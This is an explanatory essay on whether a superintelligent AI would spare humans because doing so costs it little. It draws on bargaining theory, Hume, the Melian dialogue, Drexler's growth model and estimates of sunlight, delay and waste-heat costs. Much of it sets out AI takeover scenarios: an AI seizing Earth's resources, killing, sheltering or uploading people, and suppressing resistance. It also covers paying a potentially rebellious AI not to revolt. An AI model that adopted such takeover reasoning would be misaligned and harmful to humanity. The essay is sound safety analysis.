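# Whether far more capable agents would find it cheap enough to accommodate weaker ones

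## What it means for the strong to accommodate the weak

When one party becomes much more powerful than another, the weaker party's fate depends on what the stronger one leaves it. Philosophers and historians have written about such imbalances since antiquity, mostly those between conquerors and subject peoples. AI safety researchers now study the case where humanity is the weaker party. They worry that a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every task, might have a use for the land, energy and materials that people need.

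One reply to that worry is that economic growth could make accommodating humans inexpensive. Suppose new technology makes the world's total wealth a thousand times larger. Everything humans have today would then amount to a thousandth of the whole, and a powerful AI could leave it to them and keep the other 99.9 percent. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that growth on this scale would weaken the incentives for conflict among many kinds of rivals. Some people further conclude that a superintelligence would probably honor human interests, because doing so would cost it almost nothing. The arithmetic is correct, but it is doubtful that a low cost makes this outcome probable.

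### A bargain that leaves the weaker party worse off

To accommodate a weaker party is to leave or give it enough that, by its own standards, it is no worse off than before the stronger party appeared. What it had before is its pre-contact baseline. Bargaining theory instead compares outcomes with the disagreement point, which is what each party ends up with if bargaining fails. A positive-sum bargain leaves every party better off than at the disagreement point. Such a bargain can still fail to accommodate the weaker party if its disagreement point is worse than its pre-contact baseline.

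A village farms a valley that yields 10 units of grain a year. Newcomers who have 50 units of their own settle nearby and want land that yields 6 of the valley's 10 units. They are strong enough to take it, though they would lose 3 units in the fighting.

| | Village | Newcomers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before contact | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| No agreement (the newcomers fight for the land) | 4 | 53 | 57 |
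| Agreement (the two sides split the savings evenly) | 5.5 | 54.5 | 60 |

An agreement saves the 3 units that fighting would destroy. The standard solution in bargaining theory, which John Nash published in 1950, selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement points. Here, that agreement splits the 3 units evenly. The village signs because 5.5 is more than the 4 it would have after a fight, though it used to have 10. Even if the village captured the whole saving, it would have 7, since the newcomers will accept nothing below the 53 they can get by force.

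Bargaining guarantees each side its disagreement point, which is what it would get if no deal were reached, but this need not match what that side had before the two met. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) builds a formal model of humans and AI around this gap.

In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan had already reasoned that the strong might spare the weak in order to exploit them. He imagined two people on separate islands, then put them on the same one, where each could rob the other and had to guard his own stores. If one is strong enough to kill the other, he may prefer to let him live and take what he produces. The two might then agree to something like a slave contract, in which the weaker man works for the stronger and keeps a little more than bare subsistence, because both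 would be better off than if they kept fighting.

In *Morals by agreement*, David Gauthier (1986) argued that a bargain has to start from a position that nobody has improved by making someone else's worse. He also pointed out that slaves would walk away if someone removed the chains and guards. Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, recounts Buchanan's answer that an independent life was never feasible for the slave with the master present, and so cannot serve as the benchmark.

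Buchanan was explaining such arrangements, not defending them, and his starting point seems better for explaining them because parties do bargain from what would happen if they failed to agree. But his benchmark is useless for judging whether the weaker party avoided a loss, which requires the pre-contact baseline. That baseline is a modest standard, since a village that stayed at 10 while its neighbors grew a thousand times richer would count as accommodated, though many people would still call the division unfair.

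### Exchange, fear and concern

The newcomers might have three reasons to leave the village intact. The first is exchange, since the villagers may supply something, such as salt, that would stop coming if fighting broke out. This reason can hold even when the newcomers are better at producing everything, because the villagers may have a comparative advantage in salt, meaning that they give up less of other goods to make it. The second is fear, since the villagers may be able to do damage. The third is concern, since the newcomers may value the villagers' welfare for its own sake. Unlike concern, exchange and fear depend on leverage, which is the weaker party's power to withhold something the stronger needs or to harm it.

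The three reasons add up. Let *t* be the yearly value of the salt to the newcomers, *f* the cost to them of fighting, and *c* the value they place on a unit of grain in the village's hands, relative to a unit in their own. They do better by leaving the village whole than by fighting if

*t* + *f* + 6*c* > 6.

The 6 on the right is what the newcomers would gain by taking the land, and the 6 on the left is what the village would lose. In the original example *f* is 3 and the other terms are zero, so the newcomers take the land. They would change their minds if the village had salt worth 4 or could do 7 units of damage, or if their concern for the village were greater than one half. Even then, they would only prefer accommodation to a fight, and they may prefer a hard bargain to both. With salt worth 4, an even split of the gains from agreement leaves the village with 7.5, still short of 10.

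Contractarians, who derive morality from the agreements that self-interested people would make, rely on exchange and fear alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, a party to the contract must be able to contribute something or at least to threaten disruption. That requirement could leave severely disabled people, the global poor and animals outside justice altogether, which some critics find completely unacceptable. Anyone in that position would have to rely entirely on the concern of the strong.

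### Why cheapness is not a fourth reason

How little the newcomers give up by accommodating the weak affects only the number on the right of the inequality. Suppose they come to need the valley a thousand times less, so that the 6 on the right falls to 0.006. Each reason on the left then counts for a thousand times as much relative to that number, but a reason worth zero is still worth zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point with an everyday example in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Keeping a pile of forty-one stones in the house would be almost no trouble for a person, yet almost nobody does it.

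It also matters why accommodation became easier. In the argument from growth, it becomes easier because the strong party is now so rich that 6 units of grain hardly register. But then 4 units' worth of salt from trade and 3 units of losses in battle hardly register either. Growth therefore weakens exchange and fear as reasons to accommodate the village, unless the village's usefulness or its power to do damage grows with the newcomers' fortune. Mohseni finds something similar in his model. Greater capability raises what the AI gains from human cooperation and what it could produce without humans in the same proportion, so capability alone does not make trade protect humans. Meanwhile, any fixed loss that humans can impose shrinks as a share of what the AI can produce. Concern does not weaken in this way, because the villagers still stand to lose more than half of what they live on, and a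 neighbor who cares about that at all can now act on it with less sacrifice.

So the argument from growth depends on the strong having at least slight concern for the weak. Some who expect humans to survive under a dominant AI agree. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a sufficiently dominant AI could ensure humanity's survival with few of its resources, and that survival then depends entirely on whether the AI is aligned enough with human interests that letting humanity die out is not an easy choice.

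Whether accommodating the weak requires less sacrifice as the strong party grows depends on what the strong party wants. Some goals are satiable, which means that further resources soon stop serving them. A party with only such goals eventually has no better use for the valley, so it gives up nothing by leaving it alone. Other goals are insatiable, which means that every further unit of resources serves them. A party that wants as much computation as possible gives up some computation with every field it spares, however much it already has. Mohseni grants that growth makes satisfying humans require little sacrifice. But he denies that this gives an AI without concern for humans any reason to satisfy them, though he allows that his premise of insatiable goals could be false.

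There is one way around all this, which he accepts too. If the strong party can get everything it wants without touching what the weak have, the weak keep their baseline even when bargaining fails, and the strong party needs no reason to spare them. But this requires that the strong party give up nothing by leaving the weak alone, and the arithmetic of growth shows only that it would give up little.

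### Hume's powerless creatures

In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a rational species living among humans, so inferior in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel its resentment, however badly they provoked it. He thought the laws of humanity would oblige people to give these creatures "gentle usage", but justice would not restrain people at all. The creatures could hold no rights or property against humans, and would keep their possessions only by human permission.

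The conclusion follows from Hume's account of what justice is for. He held that rules of property exist because they are useful to the people who keep them. Each person gives up the chance to take what others have, and benefits because the others do the same. Restraint toward creatures who cannot fight back brings no such benefit. In *Hume on Resentment*, the philosopher Annette Baier notes that Hume describes the creatures' position in social-sounding words such as command, obedience and tenure, yet denies that they and their masters form a society, because he thinks a society requires a degree of equality.

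That leaves compassion, which Hume calls the only check on the masters' will. He says the masters ought to be gentle but does not predict that they will be, and his examples are discouraging. He writes that humans plainly stand in this relation to animals, and that Europeans, tempted to imagine they stood in it to the native peoples of America, threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". Women fare better in his account because they had leverage, in the sense used above. Men in many nations denied them all property and had the force to keep doing so, yet women commonly broke up the men's alliance through social skill and charm and won a share in society's rights.

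Earlier in the same section, Hume comes close to the argument from growth. He pictures a world so abundant that property would be pointless, because anyone who had something taken could easily get another just as good. But that world gives everyone as much as the greediest person could want, which is impossible if someone has an insatiable goal. Its abundance is also available to everyone, whereas wealth held by the strong isn't available to the weak.

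The political philosopher John Rawls followed Hume in listing "circumstances of justice", the conditions that make fair cooperation both possible and necessary. One of them is rough equality of power. *Artificial Persons* (2026) questions whether this would hold between humans and AIs, since it depends on facts of human life such as having a vulnerable body, living a finite time and being unable to be in two places at once. If it doesn't hold, and the AIs are stronger, humans would be in the position of the weaker creatures Hume described.

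### The Athenians at Melos

In *The Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides describes what a strong party did when it refused to discuss justice. In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers against Melos, a small island that Sparta had colonized and that wanted to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta. Before attacking, the Athenian generals sent envoys to negotiate. Thucydides composed the speeches himself, so they are better evidence of how a Greek of the time understood power than of either side's exact words.

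The Athenian envoys began by setting aside questions of justice, which they said arise only between "equals in power"; otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must." They then offered to let Melos keep its territory if it became a tribute-paying ally. When the Melians asked how submission could be good for them, the envoys replied that Melos would escape the worst and Athens would gain by not destroying it. As in the village's bargain, the offer lay between the disagreement point (destruction) and the pre-contact baseline (seven hundred years of independence).

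The Melians proposed neutrality instead, which on its face would have required Athens to give up very little. The envoys refused because Athens's subjects believed that any state still independent was strong enough to make Athens afraid to attack it. A free Melos would look to them like proof of Athenian weakness, so Melian friendship would do Athens more harm than Melian hostility. A concession that is trivial in itself can do the stronger party serious harm because of what third parties infer from it, and that harm does not show up in a count of the resources involved.

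Since they could not appeal to right, the Melians appealed to Athens's interests. They argued that an attack would turn every other neutral into an enemy and that Sparta would come to the aid of its colonists. They added that Athens might itself fall one day and need to appeal to fairness for protection. The Athenian envoys judged each risk either remote or worth taking. Melos refused the terms, and the Athenians laid siege. The Melians twice captured parts of the siege lines, so they were not as helpless as Hume's creatures, but they surrendered the following winter. The Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children into slavery, and later sent five hundred colonists to settle the island.

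Hume and the envoys agree that justice no longer applies when power is unequal enough. Hume thinks the strong still have a duty to be gentle, but the envoys appeal only to interest. Once Melos had turned down the bargain, Athenian interest gave the islanders no protection.

### Four questions for every case

Any encounter between a strong party and a weak one can be examined with the same four questions.

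1. **What was the price?** This is what the strong party had to give up, or leave alone, for the weaker one to stay at its pre-contact baseline. It includes indirect costs such as the one that worried Athens.
2. **What else could the resource have bought?** A strip of desert and a strip of farmland may be equally small shares of an empire, and the empire will part with one much more readily than the other.
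3. **What was the motive to pay?** It may be exchange, fear, concern or some mixture, and the proportions matter, because a party that pays out of fear can stop when the danger passes.
4. **What was the outcome?** The weaker party's position needs comparing with its baseline as well as with its disagreement point. It also needs checking years later, since a party that expects to be stronger in future cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, a difficulty known as the commitment problem.

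## Drexler's thousandfold growth model

Eric Drexler has developed the argument from growth in more detail than most. Drexler (2018) presented it at the EA Global conference in London, and he returned to it six years later in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The title combines "utopia" with the economist's idea of a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Drexler has in mind rival people, companies and states that could plausibly beat one another. Applying his reasoning to a superintelligence that humanity could not beat is a further step.

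### Three sizes of pie

Drexler starts with two actors, A and B, dividing a fixed total of 1, so one can gain only if the other loses. He then lets the total grow by 50 percent, so that both can gain. Suppose each starts with 0.5. An even split then gives them 0.75 each. But if A takes 90 percent, A has 1.35 and B has 0.15, less than a third of what B started with.

If the total grows a thousandfold, from 1 to 1,000, and A grabs 90 percent, A gets 900 and B gets 100, which is 200 times B's original 0.5. B is no worse off than before as long as the total grows at least fivefold, because B's tenth is then at least 0.5.

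That gives B less to fear. Drexler argues that A also has less to gain, measuring utility, or how much resources matter to their owner, rather than the resources themselves. He uses a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling is worth the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. In natural logarithms, A gains 6.9 units of utility by going from 0.5 to 500 and only another 0.6 by going from 500 to 900. An even split therefore gives A 92 percent of the utility it could gain from a successful grab. If resources grew by 50 percent instead of a thousandfold, an even split would give A only 41 percent.

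The last step in Drexler's argument is that "greed brings risk." An actor who tries to take nearly everything provokes opposition that a fair offer would not. Drexler concludes that once A accounts for this, grabbing has a negative expected payoff. He doesn't assign probabilities, but they are easy to add.

### How sure a grabber has to be

Assume that a failed grab leaves A with its original 0.5, because the conflict costs it all the growth. Let *G* be the factor by which the total grows and *p* the chance that the grab succeeds. With logarithmic utility, A does better by grabbing than by accepting half if

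*p* ln(0.9*G*) + (1 − *p*) ln(0.5) > ln(0.5*G*),

which simplifies to *p* > ln *G* / ln(1.8*G*). With linear utility, where each unit is worth as much as the one before, the condition is *p* > (0.5*G* − 0.5) / (0.9*G* − 0.5).

| Growth | Even split gives A | Successful grab gives A | Break-even chance, logarithmic | Break-even chance, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.75 | 1.35 | 41% | 29% |
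| 1,000-fold | 500 | 900 | 92% | 56% |

Two evenly matched rivals, each with about a 50 percent chance of winning, would therefore fight over 50 percent growth and share thousandfold growth, whether their utility is linear or logarithmic. With linear utility, the choice to share is close and would remain so with more growth, since the threshold for fighting never rises above five-ninths. With logarithmic utility, the threshold keeps rising slowly, reaching 96 percent at millionfold growth.

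*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought, applies the same reasoning to the United States and China. If cooperation gets the world safely to abundance, either country could gain more from a smaller share of the enlarged total than it should expect from trying to win.

These results depend on how much A loses if a grab fails. If a failed grab left A with 40 percent of the enlarged total, the logarithmic threshold would fall to about 28 percent, and growth would not affect it, because every outcome would grow in proportion. If a failed grab instead destroyed nine-tenths of A's original holding, the threshold would be 82 percent even with 50 percent growth, mostly because war would be so destructive. Growth discourages grabbing only if the grabber puts the growth itself at risk. Drexler can reach a more hopeful conclusion than the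 village example allowed because A's potential loss rises with the potential gain, while the villagers could do only a fixed amount of damage.

### Drexler's footnote

Drexler concedes in a footnote that logarithmic utility alone does not shrink the utility gap between taking 50 percent and taking 90 percent as total wealth grows. Ninety percent is always 1.8 times as much as fifty, so the gap is always ln 1.8, or about 0.59. An actor who could safely take the larger share would have just as much reason to do so in a rich world as in a poor one.

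Drexler answers that the formula doesn't describe people accurately. Someone living on $100,000 a year would be much keener to double that than to receive a windfall of $200 million instead of $100 million, although both double the amount. How much a gain matters to people depends on their position when they judge it, and from today's position both windfalls look like unimaginable wealth. This seems right about most people, but they may judge from a different position once they have the money.

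Drexler therefore adds that the parties must, in effect, face a single decision about the whole expansion. Thousandfold growth amounts to about seventeen successive expansions of 50 percent. Rivals who considered only the next expansion would face the 41 percent threshold each time, and evenly matched rivals would fight at the first. At 3.5 percent a year, Drexler's figure for typical world growth, a thousandfold expansion takes about two centuries, far longer than any government plans for. He expects AI to speed up growth enough for a single decision to cover the whole expansion. The parties would also have to anticipate this growth, and in 2018 he thought that policymakers could not yet discuss such a prospect seriously. He wanted researchers to draft agreements in advance, so that governments could use them when their old assumptions failed.

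### When one side is almost sure to win

An actor certain of success takes the larger share however much the total has grown, since 900 is better than 500 on either scale. But a weaker party does not need half. Just 0.1% of the enlarged total is 1 unit, twice B's pre-contact baseline. How much could B hold out for before A preferred to fight? Suppose A would be fighting for all 1,000 units and would again fall back to 0.5 if it lost.

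| A's chance of winning | Most B could get if A's utility is linear | Most B could get if A's utility is logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 978 |
| 90% | 100 | 532 |
| 99% | 10 | 73 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 7.6 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

These figures are much more encouraging for the weaker agent than the 92 percent threshold. Even against a rival with linear utility, B can bargain for double its original holding if it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of spoiling the grab. But the figures are upper limits, and A may concede less. They also assume that A gets only one attempt and loses all the growth if it fails. A superintelligence that could fail, recover and try again would have much less to fear from B.

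The weaker party's odds may also get worse as growth proceeds. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so most of the available energy is in space. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the first country or company to reach those resources could turn a temporary lead into complete dominance without fighting anyone or making anyone poorer. Everyone else would still have their baseline but would have lost the leverage to defend it, so the commitment problem would arise again.

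Uncertainty about who is stronger can also threaten peace. In a game-theoretic model of two armed groups, *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) finds that the more likely a group is to win, the larger the share it needs to be deterred from fighting. Random shocks can shift the balance of strength, and when the possible shocks are large enough, no division guarantees peace, because either group might turn out strong enough to want more than it gets.

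Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) turns the calculation into a proposal for paying an AI that might rebel to cooperate instead. An AI with linear utility and an even chance of taking over the universe would demand more than half of it. The paper therefore proposes training AIs to value additional resources less and less, for example with the utility function 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*), where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. Such an AI would prefer a 51 percent chance of being paid about $394 to a 50 percent chance of the universe. This function has a ceiling, so a bigger prize would not change that choice, whereas under an unbounded function such as the logarithm, a big enough prize would always outweigh a fixed payment. The AI must still think that payment is likelier than a successful rebellion, and *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that an AI nearly certain of winning would not.

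### Status, power and security

Drexler's two actors want resources for what they can do with them, but people also want to outrank each other, and growth cannot give everyone a higher rank. He thinks abundance eases this problem somewhat, because large inequalities become compatible with high living standards for all. In the talk he imagined billionaires remaining the richest and building starships while the world's poorest people had only orbital spacecraft. He admits that the desire for power over others is harder to deal with. If A wants B's obedience, no division of goods that leaves B free will satisfy A, however large the total.

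A might also try to take everything out of fear, because B could use its 500 units to build many weapons and A may not trust B's intentions. Drexler claims that one actor's resources need not threaten another's safety, because sufficiently good technology could produce defenses that are useless for attack. Rivals could then avoid arms races in which each side's defensive weapons alarm the other. He leaves most of the case for this claim to other work, but it matters a great deal, because if attackers have the advantage, either side could lose its agreed half to an attack.

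In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, Ammann argues that an AI would waste effort by fighting over Earth when so much of the universe is uncontested. Ammann sets a similar condition, expecting this to keep the peace only if defense is favored over offense and no actor has a decisive advantage. Ammann also describes unequal shares as a time lag. If Alice has 2 units and Bob has 1, and both double their holdings every year, Bob always has what Alice had a year earlier. But Alice also has twice Bob's resources at any given time and could use them against him, which makes the inequality less tolerable than the lag suggests.

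### Trade between parties that want different things

In Drexler's model, A and B want the same thing. Parties with different goals may do better by trading than by splitting everything equally. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) was an early argument that agents with different values could expect to gain more from compromise than from a winner-takes-all contest.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* develops the idea with an example in which most people want a fairly ordinary utopia, while a small group of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other reachable galaxy, and both would get a future close to the best they could imagine. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) calls a future "near-best" if it achieves at least 90 percent of the value of the best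 feasible one.

The trade works because one galaxy is enough to satisfy the majority's goal, and the utilitarians, whose goal is insatiable, give up only that galaxy out of roughly ten billion. If humans have satiable goals and a powerful AI has an insatiable one, a similar division could leave both with nearly everything they want. However, both of Forethought's groups have some say over the galaxies before they trade. A group with no say would have nothing to offer for the Milky Way, and the utilitarians would be better off keeping it.

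When both parties have insatiable goals, there is much less to gain. Forethought allows for hybrid goods, which serve two goals at once. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. But the most efficient way to serve one goal is usually a poor way to serve another, and similar goals can be harder to combine than different ones. Two people devoted to different gods, for instance, can't worship both with the same act. Even a perfect hybrid could only double what each of two equal parties achieves, since each would go from half of the resources serving its goal to all of them.

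Growth may also fully satisfy the satiable goals that made trade easy. People who become rich enough satisfy their ordinary wants and spend the rest on things they can never get enough of. Forethought notes that the timing of a bargain therefore matters. A bargain made today might give many people most of what they want by providing goods they would soon have enough of, while one made after everyone is rich would have to divide resources among people who all want more without limit.

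### Threats

A party can also improve its bargaining position by threatening to do things it would otherwise have no reason to do. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he does, he is better off than if she carried out the threat but worse off than if she had never appeared, as the villagers were after their bargain with the newcomers.

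Growth gives Alice more resources to make such threats. Forethought worries that carrying them out, even with a small share of the future's resources, could cancel most of the future's value for anyone who thinks suffering outweighs happiness. It also expects people with good values to be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own to those with fewer scruples. A legal system might prevent this, but Forethought is not sure all the parties would agree to one or that it would last.

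### Many owners or one

Trade also becomes less promising when only a few people hold power, because fewer values are then represented. Majority rule has a related weakness, since a majority can ban something that matters little to it but a great deal to a minority.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives another reason to spread power widely. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. The paper describes a scenario with $100 trillion of wealth and people who want three kinds of things. They soon have enough basic goods, such as food and shelter. They never tire of simulations of themselves, which nobody else values. They also place a tiny but constant value on a consensus good, such as flourishing new civilizations, and would give up $5 billion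 worth of it for $1 worth of simulations.

| Who decides | Basic goods | Self-simulations | Consensus good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If everyone agrees to contribute, each dollar a person gives up puts $10 billion into the consensus good. That person values that $10 billion twice as much as a dollar spent on simulations, so nearly all the money goes to the consensus good. A single ruler with the same values spends nothing on it, because the ruler's contribution would not bring in anyone else's.

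The welfare of a weaker party could be a consensus good of this kind. If billions of powerful agents each cared about it very slightly, they might jointly pay for it even if none would pay alone. But each would rather the others paid. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this free-rider problem, even with very advanced technology, because an agent that expected the contract could change its own values so that it no longer cared, and leave the others to pay. It thinks a government that can tax would be more reliable.

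These results depend on the shape of people's preferences. A ruler whose private wants could be fully satisfied would spend whatever was left on the consensus good. That could be more than billions of people would spend on it, since each of them would have private wants to meet first. Forethought also observes that people today seem to devote a roughly fixed share of their money to moral causes, however much good each dollar does. In that case, neither coordination nor spreading power around would change the share. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which *Convergence and Compromise* puts at around 6 percent of the income their wealth could provide. A ruler who kept to that share after thousandfold growth would spend sixty times the world's present income on moral causes, but the weaker party would benefit only if the ruler counted its welfare among those causes.

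## What it would cost to leave Earth habitable

Humans need a stable climate, sunlight for their crops, and land to live on and farm. Several writers have estimated that a superintelligence would give up between about a trillionth and a billionth of everything it could eventually own by leaving humans all this. The estimates hold up fairly well for a patient AI with no rivals, but an impatient AI or one racing against others would have to give up much more.

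### Earth's share of sunlight

People who think Earth would be cheap to spare often start from how little of the Sun's light reaches it. Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions, so at Earth's distance it covers a sphere with a radius *d* of 150 million kilometers. Earth blocks a disc with a radius *R* of 6,371 kilometers. Its share of the light is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

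π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. That is 0.000000045 percent, the figure Yudkowsky uses in his Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. *If Anyone Builds It* has the fraction right but misplaces the decimal point in the percentage, giving 0.0000045 percent. That is a hundred times too high and would mean one part in 22 million.

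Human bodies need far less energy than Earth receives from the Sun. A person runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people run on about 800 gigawatts. NASA's *Basic Facts about the Sun* gives the Sun's output as 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, about 480 trillion times as much. The sunlight that reaches Earth is more than 200,000 times what human bodies use.

But 800 gigawatts would only keep people fed, and they also use energy to heat homes, drive and run factories. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, 25 times what human bodies use. People would need roughly that much to stay as well off as they were before contact, and it is only one part in 19 trillion of the Sun's output. Most of Earth's sunlight goes to warming the planet, driving the weather and feeding wild plants.

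An AI that wanted the rest of the Sun's light might build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the star. It could leave a gap for Earth, but *If Anyone Builds It* points out that this would take some effort. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does, so the gap would drift out of line unless the AI kept correcting it. The collectors would also give off infrared heat. If they radiated it evenly, Earth would receive about as much heat from them as it now gets from the Sun, in addition to the sunlight coming through the gap. The AI would have to aim that heat elsewhere, so the one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is the minimum it would give up.

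### Why delay could cost more than sunlight

Earth receives a small share of the output of one star. An AI able to build a Dyson swarm could probably also send probes to other stars, and nearly everything it could ever own would be in other galaxies. The expansion of the universe is carrying those galaxies away, and each year some of them become permanently unreachable.

In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates how fast the reachable universe is shrinking. A probe leaving now at the speed of light could eventually reach anything within 16.5 billion light-years, and that radius shrinks by about one light-year a year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the reachable volume shrinks each year by about three parts in 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in five billion. That is a loss of three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars a second.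 An AI that set out one second late would therefore lose far more than if it left the Sun alone.

If sparing humans slows the AI down at all, the delay is likely to account for most of the resources it gives up. Ryan Greenblatt makes this argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimating that keeping humans physically alive would slow an AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano puts the gain from killing everyone at between a billionth and a trillionth.

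Ord's rate makes it possible to check these estimates.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 44 hours | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion |
| 5 years | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 |

Greenblatt's one-month delay would lose one part in 60 billion of the available resources, and a full year's delay would lose less than a billionth. Christiano's range for the share lost corresponds to delays of two days to five years, and he guessed the delay would be closer to a month than to a year. Both men's estimates of the share lost are consistent with the delays they expect, so any doubt has to be about the length of the delays.

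Ord assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. His estimated rate of loss hardly depends on how fast the probes travel, because slower probes reach less of the universe but lose about the same proportion of it each year. Stars also burn fuel during a delay, about one ten-billionth of their lifetime supply each year in the Sun's case. Including this might increase the loss from delay by half, which is too little to affect the comparison.

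Ord concludes that a spacefaring civilization would have little reason to rush. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by one part in five billion. The same is true of a patient AI, which might well spend more than a month checking its probe design.

### Waste heat

Sparing people would slow an AI down mainly by limiting how much heat its industry could release. Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat, and a planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The rate at which it radiates energy rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so heat from industry warms the planet until it radiates as much energy as it receives.

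*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) defines the "Kelvin limit" as the point at which heat from energy use brings Earth's surface to 100 °C. More efficient technology can't remove this limit, because all the energy used ends up as heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) find that energy use growing at about 1 percent a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years.

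An automated economy could get there much sooner. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots and computers did all the work and built more of themselves. Using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, he finds that such an economy could double its output about once a year with 2017 production methods and no new technology.

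Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and its surface averages about 15 °C. By a rough calculation, industry would have to add about 1.4 percent to the absorbed heat, or some 85 times present human energy use, to warm the surface by 1 °C. Reaching 100 °C would take about 11,000 times present use. If energy use doubles along with output, the surface would warm by 1 °C after six or seven doublings and reach 100 °C after thirteen or fourteen. Fourteen doublings take nearly a thousand years at 1 percent growth, in line with Balbi and Lingam's result, but only fourteen years at Binder's rate. The calculation leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapor in warmer air, which would bring dangerous warming sooner.

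To protect the climate, an AI would have to stop expanding on Earth about seven doublings before the Kelvin limit and put its new industry in space. The delay would depend on how quickly industry in space could grow. If the AI lost all seven doublings, at a year each, it would give up about one part in 700 million of the reachable universe. The delay could be far shorter if the AI had better technology than Binder assumes, because it might double much faster or move into space long before Earth got hot.

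### A living planet, shelters or uploads

An AI that did not care about the climate could let the surface heat up and keep people in cooled shelters. It could also upload people by scanning their brains and running their minds as software. Greenblatt ranks preserving Earth as the most expensive option, then keeping people physically alive, then uploading them. The delays in this table come from Ord's rate.

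| What the AI preserves | Greenblatt's estimate of the cost | Equivalent delay | Would people be accommodated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth without catastrophic environmental damage | Probably under a billionth | Under 5 years | Yes, if they also keep their land and way of life |
| People in shelters | Probably well under a billionth | Probably under a month | Very few |
| Uploaded minds | About a trillionth, perhaps less | About 2 days | Only those who would accept being uploaded |

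Accommodating people requires more than keeping them alive. Someone moved into a shelter while the forests burn and the oceans boil survives but loses nearly everything outside it. A very comfortable shelter might suit a few people who seldom go outdoors, but almost everyone else would be below their baseline.

Uploading is harder to judge because people disagree about whether an upload of their brain would still be them. If someone believes it would, and likes the life on offer, a trillionth of the AI's resources might be enough to accommodate them fully. But someone who believes the upload would only be a copy would see uploading as the AI killing them and building a replacement. Greenblatt counts uploading without consent as death unless the person would be fine with it on reflection.

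The lowest estimates therefore don't cover what most people would consider accommodation. An AI that cared only whether human minds continued in some form could achieve that with a trillionth of its resources, while most people would want the option that takes perhaps a thousand times more. Both amounts are tiny, but an AI that cared very slightly about humans might still choose the smaller one.

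People left alive might also try to resist, so the AI would have to guard against them. Christiano expects that an established civilization of AIs could do this with much less than a trillionth of its resources, leaving humans with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of seriously inconveniencing it. A weaker AI in the middle of taking over would have to treat resistance as a more serious risk.

### When Earth is all the AI has

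These shares all compare the resources needed to spare humans with everything an AI could eventually own, but an AI would start with much less. *If Anyone Builds It* stresses that the AI would begin on Earth, where it could boil the oceans to cool its computers and turn the planet's matter into probes.

People would need nearly 40 percent of Earth's land if they lived at Bangladesh's population density and kept today's farms. Worldometer's *Bangladesh Population (LIVE)* (2026) gives that density as 1,350 people per square kilometer, and GeoRank puts the world's population at 8.27 billion. Everyone would therefore fit on about 6.1 million square kilometers, just over 4 percent of the world's land. Farms now cover roughly another third. The 40 percent total counts some fields twice, since Bangladesh's land area already includes its farms, which grow most of its rice. But 4 percent would not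 be enough to feed everyone, because few places have soil as fertile as Bangladesh's river delta.

Most people would also not consider such a move accommodation, because they would be living at about 24 times the world's current population density and many would have lost their homes. Leaving everyone where they are would put more than 40 percent of the land off limits.

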